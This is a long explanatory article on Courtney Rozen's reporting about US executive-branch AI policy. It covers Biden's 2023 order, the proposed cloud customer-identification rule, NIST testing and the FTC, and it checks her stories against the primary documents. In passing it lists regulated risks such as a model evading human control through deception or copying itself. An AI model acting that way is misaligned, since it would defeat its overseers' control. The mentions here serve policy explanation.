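# Courtney Rozen's reporting on federal agencies and executive-branch AI policy

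## Who Courtney Rozen is and how presidents make AI policy

Courtney Rozen is a Washington reporter who covers US technology policy for Reuters. She was covering the White House for Bloomberg Government, a news service on federal policy, when President Joe Biden signed his executive order on artificial intelligence in October 2023. She returned to the subject at Reuters in 2026, as the Trump administration arranged to test advanced AI models before their public release. Her AI stories mainly cover what presidents ask of federal agencies and what the agencies then ask of companies.

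Rozen joined Bloomberg Government in 2019, where a staff page from that period lists her subjects as the Department of Transportation and transportation policy on Capitol Hill. She then covered the Biden White House for four years, with technology as one subject among many. Roush (2024), in *Bloomberg Law taps Rozen to cover government workforce and efficiency*, credits her with breaking news of a Justice Department probe into COVID test fraud. He also mentions her investigation of a civil rights watchdog that failed women harmed by doctors, after which investigators revived an inquiry into one doctor.

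That notice, dated 12 December 2024, announced her move to the federal workforce beat at Bloomberg Law, a sister service for legal news. Reuters then hired her to cover government efficiency (Roush, 2025, *Reuters hires Rozen to cover government efficiency*, 24 June 2025). That beat included the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk first led. She has covered tech policy since February 2026. Roush (2026), in *Reuters taps Rozen to cover tech policy*, listed her first subjects as social media regulation, AI policy and children's online safety.

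Because of these dates, Rozen's reporting follows the earlier and later events closely but covers little of the change in AI policy between them. She changed beats about five weeks before Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, and two colleagues, Davalos and Seddiq (2025), wrote Bloomberg's story on the revocation, *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, she was about a month into the efficiency beat at Reuters. AI is still only part of her work. On her Bluesky account, Rozen (2026) describes herself as a tech reporter who still sometimes writes about federal workers and DOGE, and most of her posts that spring concerned social media and children, including a Los Angeles trial that Meta and Google lost.

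### From plan to statute

A headline about new AI "rules" may refer to anything from a plan nobody has to follow to an act of Congress. These documents differ in who can issue them, whom they bind and what it takes to undo them.

A plan has the least force because it doesn't by itself require anyone to act. The White House or an agency can publish one at any time. The AI Action Plan recommends more than 90 federal actions, but an agency had to act on each one before anything changed. A later administration can undo a plan by ignoring it.

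Voluntary agreements cover private companies, but only those that sign. The Biden administration secured commitments from more than a dozen AI companies before it issued any order. According to Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025), the companies promised, among other things, to share safety information and to conduct red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The 2026 testing program also relies on agreements. Rozen and Godoy's *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* describes it as giving government scientists access to unreleased models for risk assessments.

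Such an agreement can still give the government substantial access to AI models. In a statement on 5 May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) wrote that developers frequently give its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. But a company can decline to sign or renew an agreement without breaking any regulation.

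An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it binds federal agencies. It can reach a private company only through a power the president already holds, which is why *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) opens by invoking authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". The parts aimed at AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, which Sidley's *President Biden Signs Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* describes as historically the main source of presidential power to commandeer or regulate private industry for national defense.

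A president can easily undo a predecessor's executive order. Two days after Biden signed his AI order, Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* (2023) warned that future administrations could reverse it, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. But revoking an order does not automatically reverse what agencies have done under it. Three days later, Trump signed a second order telling his advisers to identify actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*.

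The AI Safety Institute, the model-testing body that NIST set up under Biden, survived the revocation of his executive order. Many people thought the order had created the institute, since the administration announced it a day later. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* that the institute rested on older Commerce Department powers and would continue until the president told Commerce to change course. A month after the revocation, Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, agreed that the institute had legally survived but judged it "effectively done for anyway" because of reported layoffs. That judgment proved too pessimistic, as Commerce renamed the institute CAISI later in 2025, and under that name it signed the 2026 agreements.

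A proposed rule comes next. It is a draft regulation that an agency publishes for comment, and it binds nobody until the agency makes it final. It fits the ranking awkwardly because it has less force than an executive order when it is published, but it ranks higher because it can become a binding regulation. The agency also needs authority from Congress to write it, either directly or through powers that Congress has given the president.

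One of Rozen's stories began with a chain of this kind. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president regulate certain foreign dealings in a declared emergency. In *House Document 118-75*, his message to Congress on the 2023 order, Biden said he had authorized the Commerce Secretary to issue regulations using those powers, in part because foreigners might rent American computing services to train AI models useful for cyberattacks. Three months later, Rozen and Hawkins (2024) reported in *Biden administration wants cloud providers like Amazon and Microsoft to investigate* that the government wanted cloud companies to look into foreign clients developing AI and to call them out. Their first sentence accurately uses "wants", since this was a proposal.

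A final rule has the force of law for everyone it covers, including companies. A new president cannot cancel one with a signature. The agency normally has to propose the repeal and take comments again, unless a court strikes the rule down or Congress overturns it.

A statute ranks above all of these. It becomes law when Congress passes it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. A statute can bind companies, states, agencies and the president. Only another statute can repeal it, although a court can refuse to apply it if it violates the Constitution. On AI, Rozen has mostly reported on the lack of a statute. In October 2023, Rozen and Jones (2023) noted in *New Rules Coming for Use of AI and Chat AI by Government* that Congress was still debating "whether and how to impose binding regulation". In June 2026, Rozen and David Shepardson were writing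 about a draft House bill intended to stop the states from regulating AI.

### Why Commerce takes orders and the FTC was built not to

Biden could assign much of his order's work to Commerce because it is a cabinet department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. NIST is part of Commerce, so a president can direct it through the department. Basu (2024), in *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, calls NIST a nonregulatory agency. A president can have it write a standard for testing AI models, but it cannot make companies use the standard.

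The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law and can take companies to court. Congress created it in 1914 and wanted it to be somewhat independent of the White House. It typically has five commissioners, three from the president's party and two from the other, according to BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1935, after Franklin D. Roosevelt had fired a commissioner, the Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, reasoning that the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. So a president in 2023 could urge the FTC to act on AI, but could not lawfully fire a commissioner for disagreeing.

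The Supreme Court ended that protection on 29 June 2026. Trump had removed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. The letter dismissing Slaughter gave none of the legal grounds for removal and called her service "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. She sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by the 1935 precedent, but the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) called the decision a major expansion of presidential control.

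The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts started from the clause of the Constitution that vests "the executive power" in a single president. He argued that anyone who wields part of that power must answer to the president, and that the way to ensure this is to let the president remove them at will. The FTC issues binding regulations, judges cases in-house and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. The majority counted all of this as executive power and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

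Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution has no clause on removal, that its drafters did not debate the matter, and that independent agencies go back to 1887. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept the removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of that body's "distinct historical tradition". Sotomayor fairly asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. The majority left that question open, along with others such as how far a president may directly remove the lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint, but it decided the FTC's own case outright.

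The commission keeps some independence. It still has several members, the Senate still confirms them, and its powers still come from Congress, so a president cannot expand them by executive order. Congress could respond to the ruling by taking powers back or by requiring a supermajority of commissioners for certain decisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules of that sort. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed, however, that a president would probably veto any bill that reduced these agencies' power. Meanwhile, a president can fire a commissioner who turns down a request. A story in late 2026 saying that the White House had asked the FTC to look into AI would therefore describe something close to an order, rather than the request it would have described in 2023.

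### Reading the byline record

Rozen's AI stories are harder to trace than a columnist's, because news agencies sell their copy to other outlets, which print it under their own headlines. Bloomberg Law's *Biden to Sign Broad Order Regulating AI in US Government*, from October 2023, is typical. The original is behind a paywall, and its public opening has no byline. A site for accountants ran the same text a day later under a new headline, and that reprint names Rozen and John Hewitt Jones as the reporters, with three more people assisting.

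Reprints like these confirm her byline, shared with other reporters, on the seven AI-policy stories below. Insurance Journal, a trade outlet that carries news-agency stories, lists four of them with dates and co-authors, and a Fortune author page confirms the one on cloud providers.

| Date of the bylined copy | Subject | Policy tool | Reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | The coming Biden order | Executive order | Rozen and Jones |
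| 30 October 2023 | The signing of the Biden order | Executive order | Rozen and Akayla Gardner |
| 29 January 2024 | Cloud providers and their foreign AI clients | Proposed rule | Rozen and Hawkins |
| May 2026 | Questions and answers on government model tests | Voluntary agreement | Rozen and Godoy |
| 6 May 2026 | Early access to models from Microsoft, Google and xAI | Voluntary agreement | Rozen and Aditya Soni |
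| 21 May 2026 | An expected Trump order on AI and cybersecurity | Executive order | Karen Freifeld, Rozen and Jarrett Renshaw |
| 5 June 2026 | A House draft to bar state AI rules | Statute (draft bill) | Rozen and David Shepardson |

Two other stories matter to the same history, but they can be credited only to her newsroom. Rozen may have worked on either, but no public copy shows it. Bloomberg Law's *Biden AI Order Empowers Agencies to Hit Wide-Ranging Risks* (2023) reported on a leaked draft of the Biden order. Its paywalled page has no byline, and the South China Morning Post reprint, *Biden to sign executive order requiring companies building powerful AI models to*, credits only "Bloomberg". Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) appeared after she had moved to the workforce beat.

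The headlines need separate care because editors usually write them and outlets that reprint a story change them. Bloomberg's headline on the leaked draft was about the powers agencies would gain, while the Hong Kong headline was about what companies would have to report, though the stories opened with the same sentences. A headline can also overstate the story. In February 2025, Insurance Journal printed a story by Rozen alone with a headline announcing layoffs for "About Half" the staff of a federal mortgage insurer, but the first sentence put the cut at "at least 40%".

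Some facts in articles with a confirmed byline are not the reporters' own findings. In their preview of the Biden order, Rozen and Jones got the signing date from unnamed people familiar with the matter. They credited much of what they said about the order's contents, including the assessments that AI models would have to undergo before federal agencies could use them, to a *Washington Post* report from earlier the same day.

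## Biden's October 2023 order, from leaked draft to signature

On the evening of Friday, 27 October 2023, Bloomberg Government published a story on a leaked draft of Biden's AI order, three days before he signed it. According to Bloomberg Law's public page for the story, which has no byline, the draft was 111 pages long and dated 23 October.

Axios and Politico had drafts the same day, and each newsroom emphasized different parts. Axios' *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* began with bias, reporting that the labor secretary would have to publish guidance for contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing secretary would have to publish guidance on software that screens tenants. Axios also reported a possible overhaul of the H-1B program, the main visa for skilled workers. *Sweeping new Biden order aims to alter the AI landscape*, This Week Health's summary of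 Politico's story, mentions a new AI council and concerns about copyright. Bloomberg focused on how agencies would use AI and what developers would have to report to the government.

The draft was probably close to the final text. The law firm Holland & Knight (2023) gave the signed order's length as 111 pages, the same as the draft's, though a matching page count doesn't rule out late changes. In early coverage, Axios wrote that models above a certain level of computing power would be "considered malicious" until Commerce had studied the question. But the signed order, in a passage on foreign customers of cloud companies, treats such models only as having capabilities that someone could use in malicious cyber activity. Axios may have compressed the draft's wording.

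### The report on signing day

Rozen and Akayla Gardner's report came out on Monday, 30 October, a few hours before the ceremony. In the full text that Claims Journal reprinted, they called the order Biden's most significant action yet on AI. They began with the safety tests developers would have to run and report.

They wrote that the order created "infrastructure" for standards on watermarking, which means embedding a hidden mark in AI-generated images, audio or text. The modest wording was appropriate. The order gave Commerce 240 days to report on existing ways to label and detect such content and another 180 days to write guidance, but neither step required companies to label anything.

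They reported that Biden wanted guidance to protect people from unfair algorithms in housing, benefits programs and federal contracting. He also told the Justice Department to work out best practices for prosecuting civil rights violations that involve AI. The order, they wrote, asked officials to "lessen" visa requirements for foreign AI talent. The White House described this a little more narrowly, saying officials would use their existing powers to modernize and streamline visa criteria, interviews and reviews.

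Rozen and Gardner also reported, using Bloomberg Government data, that the US had set aside $1.6 billion for AI in fiscal 2023. This money was unrelated to the order, which could not appropriate funds. They wrote that the figure would probably rise as the military released more detail about its spending.

The report says where the government got the power to impose the testing rule, when companies had to report, and which models the rule covered. Those three statements need checking against the order.

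### Customer leverage and the Defense Production Act

Rozen and Gardner wrote that the rule "leverages the US government's position as a top customer" for big technology companies. Bloomberg used nearly the same phrase in its story on the draft and in the version it published after the signing, which is preserved in Data Center Knowledge's *Biden Signs Sweeping Executive Order Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

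Section 4.2 of Biden's order told the Commerce Secretary to require the reports "in accordance with the Defense Production Act", so the reporting duty did not depend on what the government buys. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. It is best known for letting a president make companies accept contracts needed for national defense and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. It also lets the government finance the production of scarce goods and collect information from companies about the industries that defense relies on. The order does not name a particular power, but a demand for reports best fits the power to collect information.

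The order's duties under the Defense Production Act applied to any company training a large enough model, even one with no federal customers, because a developer can't avoid such duties by declining to sell to the government, as it can with conditions in a federal contract.

The legal basis for the rule was public the same day. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) gave it directly under the headline, and the White House named the act in its fact sheet. Rozen and Gardner's Bloomberg report did not mention the act and wrongly tied the rule to the government's purchasing power. Purchasing power was relevant to a different part of the order, which called for guidance on how agencies buy and use AI.

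### What companies had to report, and when

According to the report, the government would direct developers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google to run safety tests on powerful models and submit the results "before their public release", but Section 4.2 of the signed order required less.

It applied to companies that were developing, or meant to develop, what the order calls a dual-use foundation model. This is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching those abilities. The company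 had to tell the government, "on an ongoing basis", about:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training from tampering
- who owned and held the finished model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, and how the company guarded them
- how the model did in red-team tests that followed NIST's guidance, and what the company had done about the weaknesses they found

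Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how much computing power it had.

Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose these duties. NIST had until 26 July 2024 to write its testing guidance. In the meantime, companies had to hand over the results of any red-team tests they had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself.

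Section 4.2 did not tie these requirements to a model's release. Since companies had to report planned training, officials would normally learn of a model well before the public did, and Commerce could set a schedule for the other reports. But the order did not require companies to wait for test results before releasing a model, and it gave Commerce no power to approve, delay or block a release. In a separate section, Biden asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate the training and release of models that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

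The claim about timing almost certainly came from the White House. The administration wrote in its fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that the measures would ensure systems were safe "before companies make them public". Biden went further at the ceremony, according to the White House transcript, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). He said he would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", and that they would have to share "rigorous independent test results". Section 4.2 doesn't require companies to prove that their systems are safe before use or to have them tested independently.

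Other newsrooms repeated the claim. A same-day story in Carrier Management (2023) reported that developers would share results before release, while Axios' *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (2023) was more careful, at least in its headline. The administration kept to its version even after the duty took effect. In an interview that Carrier Management (2024) printed in January, White House adviser Ben Buchanan said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that companies "need to meet that bar". The president had asked companies to meet it, but the order's reporting duty did not enforce that request.

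### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Rozen and Gardner's third statement, which they attributed to a senior administration official, was that the rule would probably apply only to future systems, not those already on the market. The reason was the order's test for which models were large enough to report.

Biden told Commerce to define the technical conditions. Until it did, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

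Engineers usually estimate the computation in a training run as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from counting the arithmetic for each parameter and each token: about two operations for the model to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is:

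6 × (1 × 10^12) × (17 × 10^12) = 1.02 × 10^26

That is just over the limit. Training the same model on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and its developer would not have had to report it under the interim rule. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, or about one three-hundredth of the limit.

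The order also set a limit for computing clusters, at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity.

The official's prediction was sound. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) cited researchers' estimates that the limit exceeded the computation used to train any model so far, with OpenAI's GPT-4 just under it. Existing models escaped only because they fell below the limit. The order had no exemption for products already on sale, and it covered any model that "was trained" with more than the stated amount. Rozen and Gardner were right to include the word "likely", because Commerce could change the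 conditions, and Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) warned companies that the department might extend them to more models.

### Praise and objections

The report quoted executives from two companies, both in favor of the order. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "another critical step forward in the governance of AI technology". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said it sent the message that the government's AI would be "responsible AI". Both companies had signed the administration's voluntary commitments, and the White House had invited all 15 signatories to the ceremony. Fortune's coverage was also favorable. *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order* (Jones, 2023) included in its headline a remark that the government was, for the first time, "ahead of things".

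NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, called the order a "red tape wishlist", according to The Regulatory Review's *Examining the New Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*. The Washington Times (2023) reported complaints from Big Tech and free-market advocates that the order could smother innovation and hold the US back in the global AI race.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the fullest case that the order was too heavy-handed in *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*. It argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act to impose the reporting requirement, and that agencies could turn NIST's voluntary guidance into a "back-door regulatory regime". It also worried that the FTC, which Biden had encouraged to use its powers, would harass AI companies, and that agencies would use their purchasing to influence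 how companies build AI. It welcomed the visa provisions.

R Street had a point about the Defense Production Act, since routine reports on commercial AI models are far from the defense production Congress had in mind when it wrote the law. R Street's description of companies needing "bureaucratic permission slips" before launching a product is a much less convincing account of the order, because Section 4.2 required no permission and its reporting threshold was above every model then in existence. R Street was mostly predicting what agencies might do later, and it quoted the White House fact sheet's description of the reporting duty, which made the duty sound broader than the order did.

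Other critics thought Biden had done too little. The Regulatory Review cited complaints that the order did not require licenses for advanced models or reports on training data, and did not settle how intellectual property law applies to works made by AI. One expert said the order "largely ignores" the Treasury and other financial regulators. That criticism is roughly fair, since the Treasury's only task in the order's safety section was to report on cybersecurity practices for financial institutions.

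Several of the doubts concerned how far any president could go alone. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) pointed to gaps in federal law that an order could not fill. Tom Wheeler, a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, said effective oversight of AI would take more than the president's executive powers. Biden made a similar point at the signing, saying "we still need Congress to act".

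Rozen and Gardner's report included almost none of this. They quoted no one from NetChoice, R Street or any other opponent, and no one who wanted licensing. They did report that Congress might go further and that Biden had no position yet on how lawmakers should approach comprehensive AI regulation. The early hour may partly explain the omissions, but the version Bloomberg published after the signing still quoted no critics.

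Only Jordan Burris, who had worked on federal technology projects, including an AI order under Trump, expressed caution. He warned of "incredible complexity" in the follow-up work and said agencies would need resources, training and education to do it. By then Burris was an executive at Socure, which sells identity checks to government agencies. He argued in *New Federal Plans for AI Must Be Paired with Digital Identity Implementation* that the government should implement digital identity alongside its AI plans.

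Burris's warning did not depend on that interest, and others shared it. Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden's vast new AI order* cites Daniel Ho, of the university's AI institute, on the federal government's struggles to carry out earlier AI orders. Grande's *What To Know About The White House's Sweeping AI Directive* (2023) likewise reports that experts thought the order's effect would depend on how agencies carried it out and whether Congress backed it up. Harris and Jaikaran counted over 100 separate tasks assigned to more than 50 federal bodies, including 27 with named deliverables in the safety section alone. Bloomberg dropped Burris's warning from the version it published after the signing.

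## How Commerce, NIST and the FTC carried out the Biden order

The Biden order gave Commerce until Sunday, 28 January 2024, to propose a regulation on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The regulation would require the companies to tell the government when such a customer used their computers to train a powerful AI model. The draft came out that day, and Rozen and Hawkins reported on it early the next morning. It is Rozen's only confirmed AI story about an agency carrying out the order.

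Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced the plan two days earlier, saying cloud companies would have to report "every time" a foreign customer trained a large language model on their computers. Bloomberg Law's *US Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024), which has no byline on its public page, noted that she named no countries or firms. The proposal was much narrower than she described, covering only very large models that could help with cyberattacks.

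### Which companies, and which customers

The proposal combined instructions from Trump and Biden. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, Trump ordered Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. Biden added the reports on AI training and extended the identity checks to foreign companies that resell American cloud services.

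Rozen and Hawkins named Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency with Respect to Significant* (2024) was meant to cover many more firms. It applied to any US company, including resellers, that offers processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software, even as a free trial. Commerce estimated that between 25 and 1,837 firms would have to comply. The higher number is a loose upper bound because it includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, and Commerce thought most of them sold no cloud services.

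Rozen and Hawkins reported that Commerce "may" make an exception to the rule for foreign subsidiaries of US companies and would clarify the point. The published text went further, proposing a definition of a US provider that excluded them.

Each company would have to write and follow a Customer Identification Program. It would first collect enough information from every new customer to tell whether the customer was foreign. It would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. From foreign customers and owners, it would collect a name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would then check these, with documents or by other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. The company would keep the records for two years after the account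 closed or was last used, and certify its program to Commerce every year.

Rozen and Hawkins compared this burden to the "know-your-customer" rules for banks. *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, used the same term, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) likened the programs to those that banks have had for many years. The comparison is a good one, since banks must also form a reasonable belief about who each customer is. But the cloud version was lighter. Banks must collect an identification number and keep identity records for five years after an account closes, while Commerce dropped national identification numbers as too burdensome.

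Banks must also report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. Rozen and Hawkins wrote that cloud companies would have to "report any suspicious activity" too, but the proposal required less. Companies would have to act on malicious activity by their foreign resellers and describe how they reported such activity in general. Commerce was still asking for comments on whether they should send the government every warning sign. Rozen and Hawkins also wrote that companies would have to "devise a budget", but the proposal's sections on identification and reporting contain no such requirement. The dollar figures in the document are Commerce's own estimates of the cost of compliance.

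### Which training runs

The story also said that companies would have to reveal foreign customers' names and IP addresses. For most customers, the company would keep those details in case law enforcement asked for them. It would send them to Commerce if a foreign customer's deal might lead to the training of a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws or choosing targets.

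The company would have to report such a deal within 15 days of the deal or of learning about it. The report would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, the type of AI chip, and how the customer protected the finished model's weights. A US company that invested in a foreign AI developer by giving it cloud credits would also have to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use them to train such a model.

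Companies could not avoid the duty by choosing not to find out, because Commerce defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something was highly probable and counted willful avoidance of the facts as evidence of that awareness. They also had to describe the tools they used to detect large training runs. These requirements support Rozen and Hawkins's statement that the government wanted companies to "actively investigate" their clients.

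Their description of those clients as "developing artificial intelligence applications" was much too broad, because a foreign company building an app on an existing model would have nothing to report under this part of the rule. Commerce left the size limit to later notices. Until it set one, a training run was covered only if it passed both of Biden's interim limits, one for models and one for computing clusters. As of January 2024, no known model had passed the model limit, so the rule might at first have produced no reports. Commerce could have changed that by choosing a lower limit.

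### What Commerce could restrict

According to Rozen and Hawkins, the proposal could help Washington close one of the main routes by which Chinese companies get the computing power they need for AI. They presented the proposal as escalating the technology conflict with Beijing and quoted Raimondo on the danger of models reaching "non-state actors or people that aren't our allies".

The proposal let Commerce ban accounts or put conditions on them through two kinds of "special measures". One kind applied to a particular foreign person, the other to customers in a foreign jurisdiction. Before using either, the commerce secretary had to find reasonable grounds to conclude that the person or jurisdiction was using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The secretary also had to consult other departments and weigh the harm to US companies and legitimate business. A measure would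 lapse after 365 days unless Commerce renewed it, and companies would have at least 180 days to comply.

Commerce could not impose a special measure solely because someone trained a large model. To ban Chinese customers, it would have needed a finding about hacking, which would probably not have been hard to make. If a compliance check raised concerns about a foreign training run, Commerce could also review the transaction under its existing supply-chain rules, which allow it to block some deals with foreign adversaries. The story's forecast was therefore plausible, but it depended on further decisions by Commerce.

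### The industry's objection and the fate of the rule

Rozen and Hawkins reported that US cloud companies worried they would be at a disadvantage if allied countries did not adopt comparable restrictions. When Commerce sought early comments in 2021, before proposing the rule, some respondents had already warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. Others doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers, who know how to get around them. Together these points make a serious case against the rule, since it could drive away honest customers who dislike the paperwork without stopping people who lie about their identity.

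The comment period ran to 29 April 2024, as the story said, and drew 522 submissions, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some asked Commerce to drop the disclosure requirements, and others wanted the rule to cover fewer products and providers. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) had "grave concerns" and expected the rule to harm national security. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF supported the goal but thought the proposed methods would be ineffective.

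Commerce probably underestimated the cost of identity checks. It estimated that each check would take a manager about 20 minutes and cost $39, and it assumed that a company would check 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year. That range may be right for a small reseller, but it looks far too low for Amazon.

The fear of losing customers is more convincing for ordinary cloud services than for large training runs. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the cloud market and operate about six in ten of the world's AI data centers. In 2024, a foreign developer that needed an enormous cluster had few other places to rent one, but a small business could rent a web server from many other providers.

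Akin expected a final rule, but there is no sign that Commerce issued one. An entry in the AGORA policy database, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, listed it as not finalized, based on a copy from March 2025. In September 2025 Ramzanali was asking Congress to write know-your-customer requirements for the cloud into law. In 2026 VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, was still writing in *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* about what would happen when the final rule appeared.

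The rule still appears to be a proposal in 2026, so it binds nobody. When Trump revoked the Biden order, he removed the instruction behind the rule's AI-training reports. He left in place his own 2021 order, which called for the identity checks, so Commerce could still finish that part of the rule.

### The standards team and its deadline

Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Standards Team* (2024), published on 10 July, profiles five Commerce officials who were leading the department's work on AI. It describes a team of lawyers, engineers and national security specialists whose tasks included "determining what data should be used to train algorithms", finding ways to spot AI-generated images, and keeping the building blocks of AI from China. The article's public page has no byline, so the profile can't be credited to Rozen.

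The phrase about data suggests more power than the team had, since NIST could only advise developers. The profile does say the results were meant to be a model for companies and state and local governments.

NIST's main deadline came 16 days later, 270 days after the signing. Biden had asked it for guidance on generative AI, guidance on writing AI software securely, an initiative to develop ways of evaluating what AI can do, and guidelines for red-team tests. Inside Global Tech (2024), a law-firm blog, lists what came out by 26 July:

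| Task | What NIST had produced | Status on the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI guidance | A profile of 12 risks, including privacy, bias and intellectual property | Final |
| Secure software guidance | Practices for developers, including protection against malicious training data | Final |
| Evaluation initiative | ARIA, a pilot program for testing the risks of large language models | Under way since May |
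| Red-team guidelines | Advice on preventing the misuse of powerful models | First draft, open for comment until 9 September |

NIST also released Dioptra, free software for testing how well a model withstands attacks. This was a lot of work for nine months, and the White House announced that it was on time. But NIST had only a draft of the red-team guidelines, which the order's reporting requirement for developers relied on.

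The draft came from the AI Safety Institute, which was less than a year old. Vice President Kamala Harris had announced the institute in Britain in November 2023, during the week of an international AI safety summit. In February 2024 Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, to run it. That August the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, and by October it had begun testing major new models before release. A national security memorandum that Biden issued that month served as the institute's formal charter and gave it a central role in the government's testing of advanced models.

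### More than 100 actions on schedule

A year after the signing, the White House announced that agencies had completed "on schedule each action" the order had set for the first year, "more than one hundred in all". If the administration's count is right, the experts who doubted that agencies could keep up were too pessimistic about the deadlines. National Law Review's *300 Days Since Biden’s AI Executive Order* (2024), a law firm's table of tasks and results from September 2024, also shows agencies acting on most of the main items.

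But an agency can meet a deadline without changing anything outside the government. The cloud rule is the clearest case. Biden told Commerce to "propose regulations" within 90 days, so Commerce completed the task by publishing a draft, even though no cloud company ever had to check a customer because of it. Similarly, NIST could meet its July deadline with draft guidelines that no developer had yet used.

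Most of the White House's list describes what agencies produced, such as reports, guidance, frameworks and task forces. It also says the government hired more than 250 AI specialists. Developers had told Commerce about their safety tests, training plans and large computing clusters, so the reporting requirement was at least operating. Judging whether it made anyone safer would require knowing what officials learned from the reports and whether any company fixed a flaw as a result. For NIST's guidance, the evidence would be that developers changed how they tested their models. The White House statement includes little such evidence, though little may have existed after one year.

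### The FTC's part

Biden's order set no deadline for the FTC. It defined "agency" to exclude independent regulators and generally "encouraged" them to act "as they deem appropriate". In Section 5.3, Biden encouraged the FTC in particular to consider using its existing powers, including rulemaking, to keep AI markets competitive and to protect consumers and workers from harm. None of the seven AI stories with Rozen's confirmed byline is about what the commission did next.

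In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and it published a report on the partnerships a year later. In September 2024 it announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases against companies it accused of making deceptive claims about AI or selling AI tools that could deceive people.

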